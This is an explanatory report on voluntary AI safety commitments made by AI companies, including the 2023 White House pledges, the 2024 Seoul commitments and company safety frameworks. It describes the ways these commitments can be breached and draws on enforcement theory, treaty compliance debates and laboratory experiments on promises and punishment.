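# Penalties and follow-up for broken AI safety commitments: evidence from AI and from other regimes

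## What AI companies have promised and what counts as a breach

AI safety commitments are voluntary public promises by AI companies to follow certain safety practices, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Since 2023, most of the leading developers have made such promises, some jointly to governments and some in their own documents. For most of that time, nobody outside the companies was responsible for checking whether they kept these promises or had an agreed way to penalise them for a breach. Much of the evidence on what makes such promises change a company's behaviour comes from other industries. Applying it to AI first requires knowing what the AI companies promised.

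### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to a list of eight promises with the administration of President Biden. Under the terms in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), each company would:

1. test its models by "red-teaming", in which people inside and outside the company try to make a model misbehave;
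2. share information about risks with other companies and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish a report on abilities, limits and safety tests with each significant new model;
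7. give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

An outsider could detect breaches of some of these promises far more easily than others. Anyone can check whether a company has published a report on a new model, but there is no comparable test for whether it has given research "priority". It is also hard to say what would breach the eighth promise.

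The July terms were also narrow. Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Within days, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that these promises did not cover systems that were only as capable as GPT-4 (CNAS, 2023). The word "current" was also ambiguous. If it meant the date of each release, a company that trailed the leader could keep releasing models without having to test or report on any of them. If it meant July 2023, the promises covered nearly every strong model released since.

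Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains the same eight promises but applies them to models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company itself had produced. This suited firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, whose products the July wording might never have covered. However, it also meant that a company could release a new model slightly weaker than its best without the commitments applying. The September version also has more qualifiers. For instance, red-teaming had to address the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". In July 2024,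 Reuters reported in Ayyub and Shakil's *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks* (2024) that Apple had become the sixteenth signatory.

Neither version provided for monitoring or a penalty. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), identified one indirect route to enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and it had already treated some companies' broken public promises as deception. The White House presented the commitments as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force.

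### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next set of promises was international and more specific. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. All seven of the first White House signatories took part, as did Cohere and IBM. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. By 7 February 2025, four more companies had joined, bringing the total to twenty, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

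Their central promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published document on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. The full terms are in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a public archive of AI policy documents. Each company would set thresholds, or levels of risk it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose them and how it planned to keep its models below them. It would not develop or deploy a model at all if, "in the extreme", no safeguard could keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies also promised to follow their own frameworks, to staff and fund the work, and to report publicly on their progress.

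These terms leave much to the companies' discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and assesses whether the remaining risk falls below them. It may withhold commercially sensitive details from the public if the harm of disclosure would outweigh the benefit. It must explain "how, if at all", outsiders help to assess its framework and its conduct, so it could comply by stating that they do not. It may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. Like the White House commitments, these terms provide for no monitoring body and no penalty.

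### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Twelve companies had a published framework in September 2026, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every public version of these documents. The companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had listed the same twelve nine months earlier in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

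Many of the promises in these frameworks are if-then commitments, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as conditional rules that trigger a particular response once a model reaches a capability the company defined in advance. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has such a rule for biological and chemical weapons. It applies to models that can give a novice (someone with only a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered. OpenAI labels this capability level High. If a model reaches it, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to apply suitable security controls while developing it. The next level up, Critical, includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous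 new threat. At that level, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

Words such as "meaningful" and "sufficiently" require judgement, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself. xAI's framework of December 2025 was more specific. One of its deployment criteria was that a model give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public honesty test that an outsider with access to the model could rerun. The threshold was not demanding, and xAI replaced it with a qualitative standard in June 2026.

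If-then rules sometimes have an effect. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution. The rules are supposed to work this way, though the evidence comes from the companies.

Some of the frameworks lack parts that the Seoul text called for. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. A company can therefore publish a framework on time and still fall short of its Seoul promise because the framework is incomplete. It can also publish a complete framework and then not follow it.

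California and the European Union now attach legal duties to these documents. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office.

### Compliance, adequacy and follow-up

Compliance means that a company did what it promised, and adequacy means that keeping the promise would reduce the risk enough. A company that sets its danger threshold so high that no model will ever reach it can comply perfectly without making anyone safer. Another company might write a strict framework, miss one of its own deadlines, and still operate more safely than a rival that promised almost nothing. The distinction matters for penalties because only a company that promised something definite enough to break can be penalized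 for a breach. The Seoul text also makes this distinction by having companies explain separately how outsiders help assess a framework's adequacy and the company's adherence to it.

Verification means that someone other than the company checks whether it has kept a commitment. A company's own assurance does not count, even when an outside body publishes it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers, lists Anthropic as "substantially implemented" in its company-by-company table, *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), but it bases that entry on the company's answer to a survey. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the institute could establish that a framework existed but not how far the company had put it into practice. Bengio and colleagues write that outside assessments of compliance remain limited because most frameworks are recent, little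 of the relevant information is public, and no standard external audit exists.

Follow-up means the reporting, verification, questions, deadlines for correction and, if needed, penalties that come after a promise. A penalty, or sanction, is a negative consequence that someone imposes for a breach. Fines and court orders are the obvious kinds, but exclusion from a group, lost business and bad publicity also count. By this broad definition, the Seoul signatories did risk a penalty, since any journalist could embarrass a company that broke its word. But nobody had undertaken to do so, and a company could not know in advance what penalty a given breach would bring.

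### Five kinds of breach

A **missed deadline** is the easiest breach to establish, because it only requires checking whether a document was published by a given date. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list from after the Paris summit, lists six Seoul signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. None of these eight companies appears among Zhu's twelve. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still recorded no published framework for Zhipu, now Z.ai, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Some cases are borderline. For example, xAI had published a draft by the Paris summit but no final version until August 2025, and whether the draft satisfied the promise is debatable.

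**Missing disclosure** means that a company did not publish information it said it would publish. The Seoul signatories may change their approach if they give their reasons in public. Zhu looked for a changelog, a post or any other statement from xAI about the four revisions of its framework between February 2025 and June 2026, and found none. Proof of this kind of breach is always a little weaker than proof of a missed date, because a search can miss a statement that exists.

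A **skipped procedure** is a step, such as a test or a review, that a company promised to take but did not. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This account is second-hand, and the developers may have given access later. Without an agreed timetable, it is hard to say when a delay becomes a breach.

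The most serious kind of breach is a **threshold crossed without the promised response**. Suppose OpenAI's tests placed a model at the High level for biological weapons and the company released it before the safeguards were ready. To establish the breach, an outsider would need the test results, their date and the state of the safeguards on the day of release, all of which the company holds. A company may also avoid a formal breach by testing half-heartedly and never finding that its model has crossed the threshold. METR found that only seven of the twelve frameworks commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing.

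The remaining kind is a **promise weakened before it falls due**. Meta's February 2025 framework barred the release of any model at its High risk level. In the April 2026 version, the rule became "Deploy with mitigations". According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally when danger was near, and some had made pausing conditional on what competitors did.

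This last kind is hard to penalise mainly because it is debatable whether it is a breach at all. If no Meta model had reached the High level by April 2026, when the old rule ended, Meta never broke that rule. Meta also recorded the change in its change log, and the Seoul text allows companies to change course if they explain themselves. Under a contract, if one party announces in advance that it will not perform, the other can have a claim at once. A pledge to the public usually has no other party who could bring such a claim.

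Not all such revisions are bad. Some early thresholds rested on poor science, and a company that expected punishment for every change would write a vaguer promise in the first place. Someone would have to decide which changes gave up safety without good reason. That is a judgement about adequacy, and comparing a company's conduct with its text cannot settle it. Even that comparison goes wrong when a company changes the text quietly because, as Zhu observes, an auditor who works only from the current text takes every silent change as the new baseline.

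## Theory: when a promise is kept and how penalties should rise

Economists developed most enforcement theory for crime and pollution, where a law sets the penalty. The same theory applies to voluntary commitments, except that when no law sets a fine, the penalty for a breach has to come from customers, investors, rivals, the press or a government that might legislate later.

### The deterrence calculation

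Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. On this view, people offend when they expect to gain more from the offence than from any other use of their time and money. The state can make offending less attractive by raising either the chance of conviction or the size of the punishment. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of research on pollution rules, gives the version for a company: it complies if doing so costs no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection. Exposure can also bring other losses, such as customers who leave. With those included, a company keeps a promise when:

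*cost of complying ≤ chance of detection × (fine + other losses)*

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by skipping a safety test, perhaps by releasing its model a month earlier. One rule caps the fine at $1 million, and another sets it at 3% of annual turnover. California's AI law uses a fixed cap, and the EU's uses a percentage. The table shows the expected fine in millions of dollars, using invented figures.

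| Chance of detection | Fine capped at $1 million | 3% of a $10 billion turnover | 3% of a $1 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 60 | 6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 150 | 15 |
| 100% | 1 | 300 | 30 |

Under the cap, the company comes out $49 million ahead even if the regulator is certain to catch it. The percentage fine deters the company with a $10 billion turnover once the chance of detection exceeds one in six. It never deters the smaller company, whose maximum fine of $30 million is less than the gain. A percentage fine is therefore weak against a young AI company that has little revenue but a lot to gain from an early release. Other losses could make up the difference, but at a 20% chance of detection, the capped fine deters the company only if exposure costs it a further $249 million.

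Becker also showed why governments are tempted to combine rare inspections with huge fines. Inspectors and courts cost money, while a fine only transfers it. If offenders care only about the average outcome, a state can halve the chance of conviction, double the fine and get the same deterrence for less money. But Becker noted that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. He also cited evidence that offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its size.

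Fines also have upper limits. Heyes lists statutory caps, political resistance to penalties that look arbitrary, and the wealth of the company, which can't pay more than it owns. Some corporations deliberately lower that last limit by moving their riskiest activities into a subsidiary with few assets.

What economists call marginal deterrence is another reason not to set every fine at the maximum, and it is the basic case for graduated penalties. The size of a fine affects whether a company breaks a rule at all. Once the company has decided to break it, how far it goes depends on how much the fine rises with the seriousness of the breach. If publishing a report a week late and releasing a dangerous model both carry a $300 million fine, a company that has already missed its deadline has nothing more to lose by releasing the model.

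Companies also react to enforcement in ways that the simple formula leaves out. Heyes describes models in which they spend money to make their operations harder to inspect, or on lawyers who argue the fine down. In some of these models, more frequent inspections or stricter standards make pollution worse, because companies put their money into concealment or litigation. Heyes concludes that where concealment is easy, regulators should inspect less often but more thoroughly. This argument probably applies to AI companies, which can conceal a great deal by not keeping records of their internal tests.

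### Penalties that depend on past conduct

Pollution enforcement in the United States was long a puzzle for this theory. Heyes cites figures for Connecticut, where officials recorded about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, with an average fine of $221. Firms still seemed to comply most of the time. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington suggested that small fines can have a larger effect if the regulator treats firms differently based on their compliance record.

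Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, assign numbers to Harrington's model. The regulator sorts firms into two groups. In the lenient group, it inspects a firm in 20% of periods and fines a violation 50. In the strict group, it inspects a firm in 50% of periods and fines a violation 300. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict one. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group has a 90% chance of returning to the lenient one. Complying costs 200 per period.

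A firm in the strict group that looked only at the current period would violate, since the expected fine is 150 and complying costs 200. But complying also gives it a 45% chance of returning to the lenient group, where it can violate at an expected cost of only 10 per period. If the firm weights each period's costs at 90% of the previous period's, its total future costs are about 877 if it starts in the strict group and 599 if it starts in the lenient one. A 45% chance of saving that difference in the next period is worth about 112 today. That is more than the 50 the firm would save by violating, so it complies.

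The extra incentive comes from the prospect of lenient treatment. If a firm that passes an inspection returns to the lenient group only 10% of the time, the firm does better to stay in the strict group and keep violating. Another economist, Joseph Greenberg, had proposed adding a third group for habitual offenders, which firms could never leave. Cason and Gangadharan note that this can greatly reduce violations, but only if inspectors never make mistakes. If they sometimes accuse a compliant firm, every firm eventually ends up in the third group.

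Harrington's scheme has a serious limitation for safety rules. The firm in this example violates whenever it is in the lenient group, about 69% of the time. According to *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001), sorting firms by record has no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance. A firm that always complies never enters the strict group, so the threat of the strict group cannot be its reason for complying. The expected fine in the lenient group must by itself exceed the cost of complying. Sorting firms by record may therefore suit late reports and incomplete disclosures, where a regulator can tolerate some breaches, but it is much less suitable for a promise not to release a model without safeguards.

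The result also may not hold when firms have different costs that the regulator cannot observe, as Raymond (1999) showed in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*. People also respond less sharply than the model predicts. When Cason and Gangadharan gave these numbers to students, the strict group chose to comply 63% of the time and the lenient group 11%, compared with predictions of 100% and 0%.

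*Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) models a regulator that gets a similar effect by tolerating breaches in one area in return for compliance in another. Suppose two rules each cost a company 15 to follow, and the maximum fine for each breach is 10. The company will break both and pay 20. If the regulator offers to overlook one breach in return for compliance with the other rule, the company pays only 15 and accepts. However, the same offer lets a company that would have followed both rules break one. Campaigners can undermine both this strategy and Harrington's by suing over every breach, which leaves the regulator no leniency to offer.

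### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

All these schemes assume that the regulator finds breaches by inspection. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) proposed encouraging offenders to report themselves by charging those who do the full fine multiplied by the chance of detection, or slightly less. With a full fine of $300 million and a 20% chance of detection, a company that reports itself would pay $60 million or slightly less.

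The discount does not weaken deterrence, because a company deciding whether to skip a test expects to lose $60 million if it stays silent and about the same if it confesses. But the regulator no longer has to investigate companies that confess, and it learns of breaches it would otherwise have missed. The discount should shrink as evidence accumulates, from a large reduction for a company that comes forward before anyone suspects a breach to a small one for a company that waits until investigators have most of the evidence.

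Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why some offenders still keep quiet. The discount may be too small, or the offender may underestimate the risk of detection or not know it has broken a rule. Some also know that they are less likely than average to be caught.

Bad publicity also discourages AI companies from confessing. Suppose that exposure would cost the company in the example another $100 million in lost business, whether it confesses or the regulator catches it. Staying silent then carries a 20% chance of losing $400 million, an expected cost of $80 million. Confessing costs $100 million even if the regulator waives the entire fine. A discount on the fine therefore won't be enough unless the regulator can also keep the report confidential for a time, raise the chance of detection or impose a heavier penalty for concealment.

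The gap between the penalty for a breach and the penalty for hiding it matters even more when a quick response can limit the harm. In Heyes's example, a tanker captain who faces a very heavy penalty for an oil spill may not report it, hoping that nobody traces it to the ship, and the clean-up starts too late. An AI company that discovers a stolen model or a failed safeguard could face a similar choice.

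### The enforcement pyramid

The models so far assume that companies maximize profit. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) observe that companies, and the people in them, have different motives. Some want to do the right thing and need only a reminder, while others respond only to a threat. A regulator that always punishes will alienate companies that would have cooperated, while the rest will exploit a regulator that always persuades. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates first, punishes a company that does not cooperate, and forgives it when it does.

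The enforcement pyramid puts this into practice. At the base, the regulator tries to persuade the company to comply. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, and finally measures such as closing the business. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes enforcement as always starting at the bottom, with appeals to social responsibility. One reason to start there is that coercion can weaken a person's own wish to comply, an effect Heyes discusses as "motivational crowding-out". *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of pollution enforcement, found evidence that increasing the likelihood or size of penalties can backfire when enforcement is weak.

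Ayres and Braithwaite propose a second pyramid for types of regulation, rising from self-regulation to detailed government rules. One of the levels in between, enforced self-regulation, closely resembles a safety framework with legal force. Each company writes its own rules, a public body approves them, and the state enforces them if the company does not. California's requirement to publish a framework and comply with it is similar, but no public body has to approve the framework.

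Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the tougher the last resort at the top of a regulator's pyramid, the less often the regulator will need to use it. A company that expects to lose its licence if it holds out has a reason to settle at the warning stage. But if a company believes the regulator would never halt its work, perhaps because the government wants a domestic AI leader, the most it expects to lose is the heaviest fine. If that fine is $1 million, the company in the earlier example can ignore every step of the pyramid.

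A second objection applies even if the penalties at the top of the pyramid are credible. The pyramid works only if there is time for a company to break a rule, receive a warning and improve. This is reasonable for late paperwork, but a single release of a model that helps someone build a biological weapon could cause enormous harm before the regulator reaches the second step. The regulator could apply the pyramid to earlier failures, such as a missed test or a weak security control, which usually cause no harm the first time. For the release itself, it would have to depart from the principle of persuading first, either by starting near the top or by requiring approval in advance.

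### Why companies keep promises that nobody enforces

A company may keep a voluntary promise because it fears a law that would cost it more. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models agreements between a regulator and a polluter under such a threat, and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) develops the analysis. The polluter will agree if the voluntary measures cost no more than the law's cost multiplied by the chance that it passes. The regulator will agree if it expects at least as much net benefit from the voluntary measures as from waiting for the law.

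Suppose a law would cost an AI company $80 million and has a 50% chance of passing. The company would accept voluntary measures costing up to $40 million, and the regulator would want at least half the net benefit of the law. An agreement can satisfy both, particularly if the voluntary route lets the company reach the same level of safety more cheaply. The terms depend on bargaining power. If the company has all of it, the regulator gets only its minimum, which is what it could expect from waiting to see whether the law passes.

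If the chance of legislation falls to 10%, the company will accept measures costing no more than $8 million. This gives it a reason to weaken an existing promise as well as to refuse a new one. The threat of legislation that led the company to sign may be gone by the time the promise becomes expensive to keep.

The threat of legislation is harder to use against a whole industry, because a law would affect every company and each would prefer that the others prevent it. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) considered firms that face a new tax unless the industry as a whole meets a target. They found that some firms still have a reason to take part while others free-ride, because without them the agreement would collapse and bring on the tax. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* concludes that when everyone benefits equally from a voluntary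 effort, no agreement forms unless the regulator sets a target for the industry. The White House and Seoul commitments had no such target, and neither text committed a government to legislate if too few companies complied.

A company also has reason to keep a promise if it will deal with the same regulator again. Suppose a good relationship with the regulator is worth $10 million a year to the company because it brings fewer inspections and quicker decisions. If the company values each year at 90% of the one before, all the future years together are worth $90 million today, and it would not risk them for a one-time gain of $50 million. If it values each year at only 80% of the one before, they are worth $40 million and it breaks its promise. *Cooperation deterrence and the ecology of regulatory enforcement* applies this reasoning to both sides, since a regulator may also be tempted to abandon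 cooperation and enforce every rule strictly.

Customers, like regulators, can give a company a reason to keep its promises. Cavaliere (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, showed that a firm selling only once may let environmental quality slip because buyers cannot check it, but a firm that sells repeatedly may invest in a reputation for quality. Both kinds of pressure work only if the company expects a long future. An AI developer that believes the next two years will decide who dominates the industry may care little about its reputation after that.

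Companies can also form a club whose members share a reputation. Membership signals to customers and governments that a company is responsible, and fear of losing it can lead members to keep their promises. But one member's bad conduct harms all the others. Suppose twenty companies each gain $20 million from their club's good name, and a scandal at one would end that gain for all of them. If a member skips the $50 million test and a scandal follows, it loses only $20 million, while the other nineteen lose $380 million between them. Members therefore have good reason to inspect one another and expel cheats, but a club without inspection may attract the companies that most need to improve their image. The Seoul signatories appear together on a list, but the text they signed has no procedure for removing a company from it.

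### Managing compliance or enforcing it

International lawyers and political scientists have debated a similar problem, since treaties also bind parties that no higher authority can easily punish. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They blamed most breaches on ambiguous wording, a lack of money or expertise, and the time it takes to change how an economy works. They thought sanctions were costly and did little about such problems, so they recommended managing compliance through openness, help for parties in difficulty, and procedures to settle what the treaty means.

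In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance with treaties was often high and enforcement rare, but argued that many treaties asked states to do little more than they would have done anyway. They used "depth" to mean how much change a treaty requires. The deeper an agreement is, the more a party can gain by cheating, and the stronger the punishment has to be to deter it. High compliance with shallow agreements therefore does not show that deep ones can survive without enforcement.

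Both accounts fit parts of the AI commitments. Terms such as "sufficiently minimize" leave room for honest disagreement, and a small developer may lack the staff to test for biological risks. Questions and technical help would address these problems better than a fine. But a company that keeps an easy promise, such as publishing a document, may still break a promise to halt a profitable model. To tell the two accounts apart, an investigator would need to know what the company would have done without the promise, and how it behaved once keeping the promise would hurt its business. A company that stays in breach after someone has clarified the wording and offered help is probably acting on its incentives. This supports starting with management and keeping penalties available, as the enforcement pyramid does.

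### A model of safety commitments in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) applies some of these ideas to AI. In its model, developers race in pairs towards a large prize, such as control of a market. In each round, a developer acts safely or unsafely. Acting safely costs money. An unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

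The table gives one developer's average payoff per round, worked out from the model's formulas with a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 steps and a 60% risk of disaster.

| Developer's own choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Yet if both are unsafe they get 31 each, compared with 51 each if both are safe. This conflict exists when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. At lower risks, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones because they reach the prize faster. At higher risks, safe behaviour spreads without any enforcement.

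Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to act safely. The promise takes effect only if both agree to it, and making it may carry a small cost. A developer follows one of five strategies:

1. commit and act safely if the rival also commits, but never punish;
2. refuse to commit but act safely anyway;
3. commit and then act unsafely;
4. refuse to commit and act unsafely;
5. commit, act safely if the rival also commits, and punish a rival that breaks its promise.

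Punishment slows the cheat down, and the developer that punishes also loses some speed. In another version, an outside institution punishes cheats instead, so there is no fifth strategy. Neither version punishes a developer that never made a promise. Over many rounds, developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most, and the model calculates how common each strategy becomes.

The option to commit worked better than punishing all unsafe behaviour. When risk was low, most developers refused to commit and moved fast, which is the best outcome for the group in this model. Punishing all unsafe behaviour would have slowed them down. In much of the range where individual and group interests conflict, developers that committed and punished cheats did best. They also acted unsafely towards rivals that refused to commit, so those rivals gained no advantage by refusing. Results were similar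 when an outside institution did the punishing, though weaker when it imposed a smaller loss of speed.

The punishment had to be effective. When it slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers that committed and then cheated could survive. Punishment also depends on detection, and the model assumes that a partner or institution always sees a broken promise. If it saw only half of them, the average punishment would be half as large, much as if the penalty itself were weaker. A rival may see no sign that an AI company has skipped an internal test. The rival would also need some way to slow the company down, which a modest fine would not do. Han and colleagues suggest damage to a company's public reputation as one possibility.

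The model's definition of the best outcome is also narrow, because it leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. The unsafe developer loses its winnings in a disaster, but nothing else is counted for the public. If a disaster also harmed the public, unsafe development would be undesirable at risks well below 33%, including in cases that count as useful innovation in the model. A voluntary scheme that lets developers opt out without penalty in those cases would then be too lenient.

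The conclusions of formal models like these follow from assumptions, and the models cannot show how often those assumptions hold. Nor do they give the real chance that an outsider would discover a skipped AI safety test, or how much business the company would lose as a result. Models also tend to treat a company as a single decision-maker, although its safety and sales teams may want different things. Heyes notes that some firms report honestly even when no one checks, which a model of pure self-interest cannot explain. Experiments are needed to find out how many people, without enforcement, keep promises they would gain by breaking, and how people respond to punishment.

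## Laboratory experiments on promises and punishment

Economists have studied both questions by having people, usually students, play games for real money. In these games, each player earns more by acting selfishly, but the group earns more if everyone cooperates. No court enforces the players' promises, so a promise works only if players feel bound by it or fear how the others will react.

### Two standard games

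In a public-goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a shared project. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put students in groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens per round. Every token a student contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member of the group, including the contributor. Each student ended the round with 20 tokens if nobody contributed and 32 if everyone contributed everything. But a student who kept everything while the other three contributed everything got 44 and left them with 24 each.

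A common-pool game models the overuse of something like a fishery. Each player divides tokens between an investment with a fixed return, such as 5 cents per token, and a shared resource. The resource pays well at first, but its yield falls as the group puts more into it. A player who puts more into the resource keeps the proceeds, while the whole group bears the fall in yield.

### Talk, fines and both

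*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) used common-pool games to compare talk alone, punishment alone, and the two together. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) summarises the results of this line of experiments.

In the main experiments that allowed talking, players left their computers before each round, discussed face to face what everyone should invest, and then returned to decide in private. They learned only the group's total, so they could tell that someone had broken the agreement but not who. When each player had 10 tokens, groups earned 37% of the maximum if they could not talk and nearly 100% if they could. Players broke their agreements in 19 of 368 decisions. A remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to get a cheater to comply again.

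With 25 tokens, players could overuse the resource far more, and they broke their word more often. In some of these groups, a player could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. The table shows the results with 25 tokens.

| What players could do | Average return, as a share of the maximum | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | no agreements |
| Fine, without talking | 39%, but fees and fines wiped out the gain | no agreements |
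| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Talk once, then fine | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | not given |
| Agree on their own plan and fines (four groups) | 93% | 4% |
| Same opportunity, but no such agreement (two groups) | 56% | 42% |

Fines helped little in groups that had not talked. Some players who were fined even took revenge on low investors, whom they suspected of fining them. The power to fine helped much more after a single conversation, probably because players then had an agreement to enforce.

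Other differences between the groups could account for some of these results. Players who could fine one another also saw each person's investment, while players who could only talk did not. The groups that wrote their own rules were made up of experienced players, and the four that reached agreement may have been more cooperative from the start than the two that did not.

### Why people keep their word

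People may keep a promise because they care about keeping their word, or only because they dislike disappointing someone who is counting on them. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) reports an experiment with 192 students that separated these explanations. Pairs of students exchanged short messages, and most promised to be generous if they got the chance. The computer then chose one student in each pair, who could either take €14 and leave the other with nothing, or take €10 and give the other a five-in-six chance of €12.

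Before the decision, half of the deciding students got a new partner and could read the messages that partner had received. The partners did not know whether a switch had happened, so a partner who had received a promise had the same reason to expect generosity whether or not the student now deciding had made it.

Students who had made a promise and still had the same partner were generous 73% of the time. With a new partner, the figure was 54% if someone else had made that partner a promise and 52% if no one had. The deciding students believed that partners expected about as much after someone else's promise as after their own, so expectations cannot explain the gap between 73% and 54%. They seem to have cared about keeping their own word to the person they gave it to. Even so, about a quarter of those who could keep their own promise broke it to gain €4.

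Another person's promise had almost no effect on these students. That is a bad sign for corporate pledges, because the executives who decide whether to release a model may not have signed the commitment themselves and may feel little personal obligation to keep it. Companies also make their pledges to the public, whereas each student had made a promise to one person.

### Pledge and review

AI companies mostly write their own promises, and outsiders then comment on them. The Paris Agreement on climate change works similarly. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested this approach with a game played by 195 students in groups of five. Each student had 5 chips worth €0.10 and 15 worth €1, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each member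 lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily to zero at 100 chips.

Each group of students first set a target. Each student then pledged an amount and contributed in two stages, and the students could see one another's figures throughout. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Depending on the version, they did this after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's pay.

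Grading mainly raised what students promised. When it came after the pledges or at the end, students proposed group targets about 13 chips higher than without grading, and higher targets led to higher pledges. Grading after the pledges or midway made no statistically significant difference to contributions. With grading at the end, groups contributed 19% more, and the average chance of the €20 loss fell from 84% to 62%. That improvement would be valuable if real, but each version had only nine or ten groups, and a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in nine if grading had no effect.

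Students who pledged little nearly always contributed little, while those who pledged a lot only sometimes contributed a lot. In the grading at the end, a student who had pledged more got a worse grade than one who had contributed the same amount but pledged less. This kind of grading punishes broken promises, but it also gives people a reason to promise less next time.

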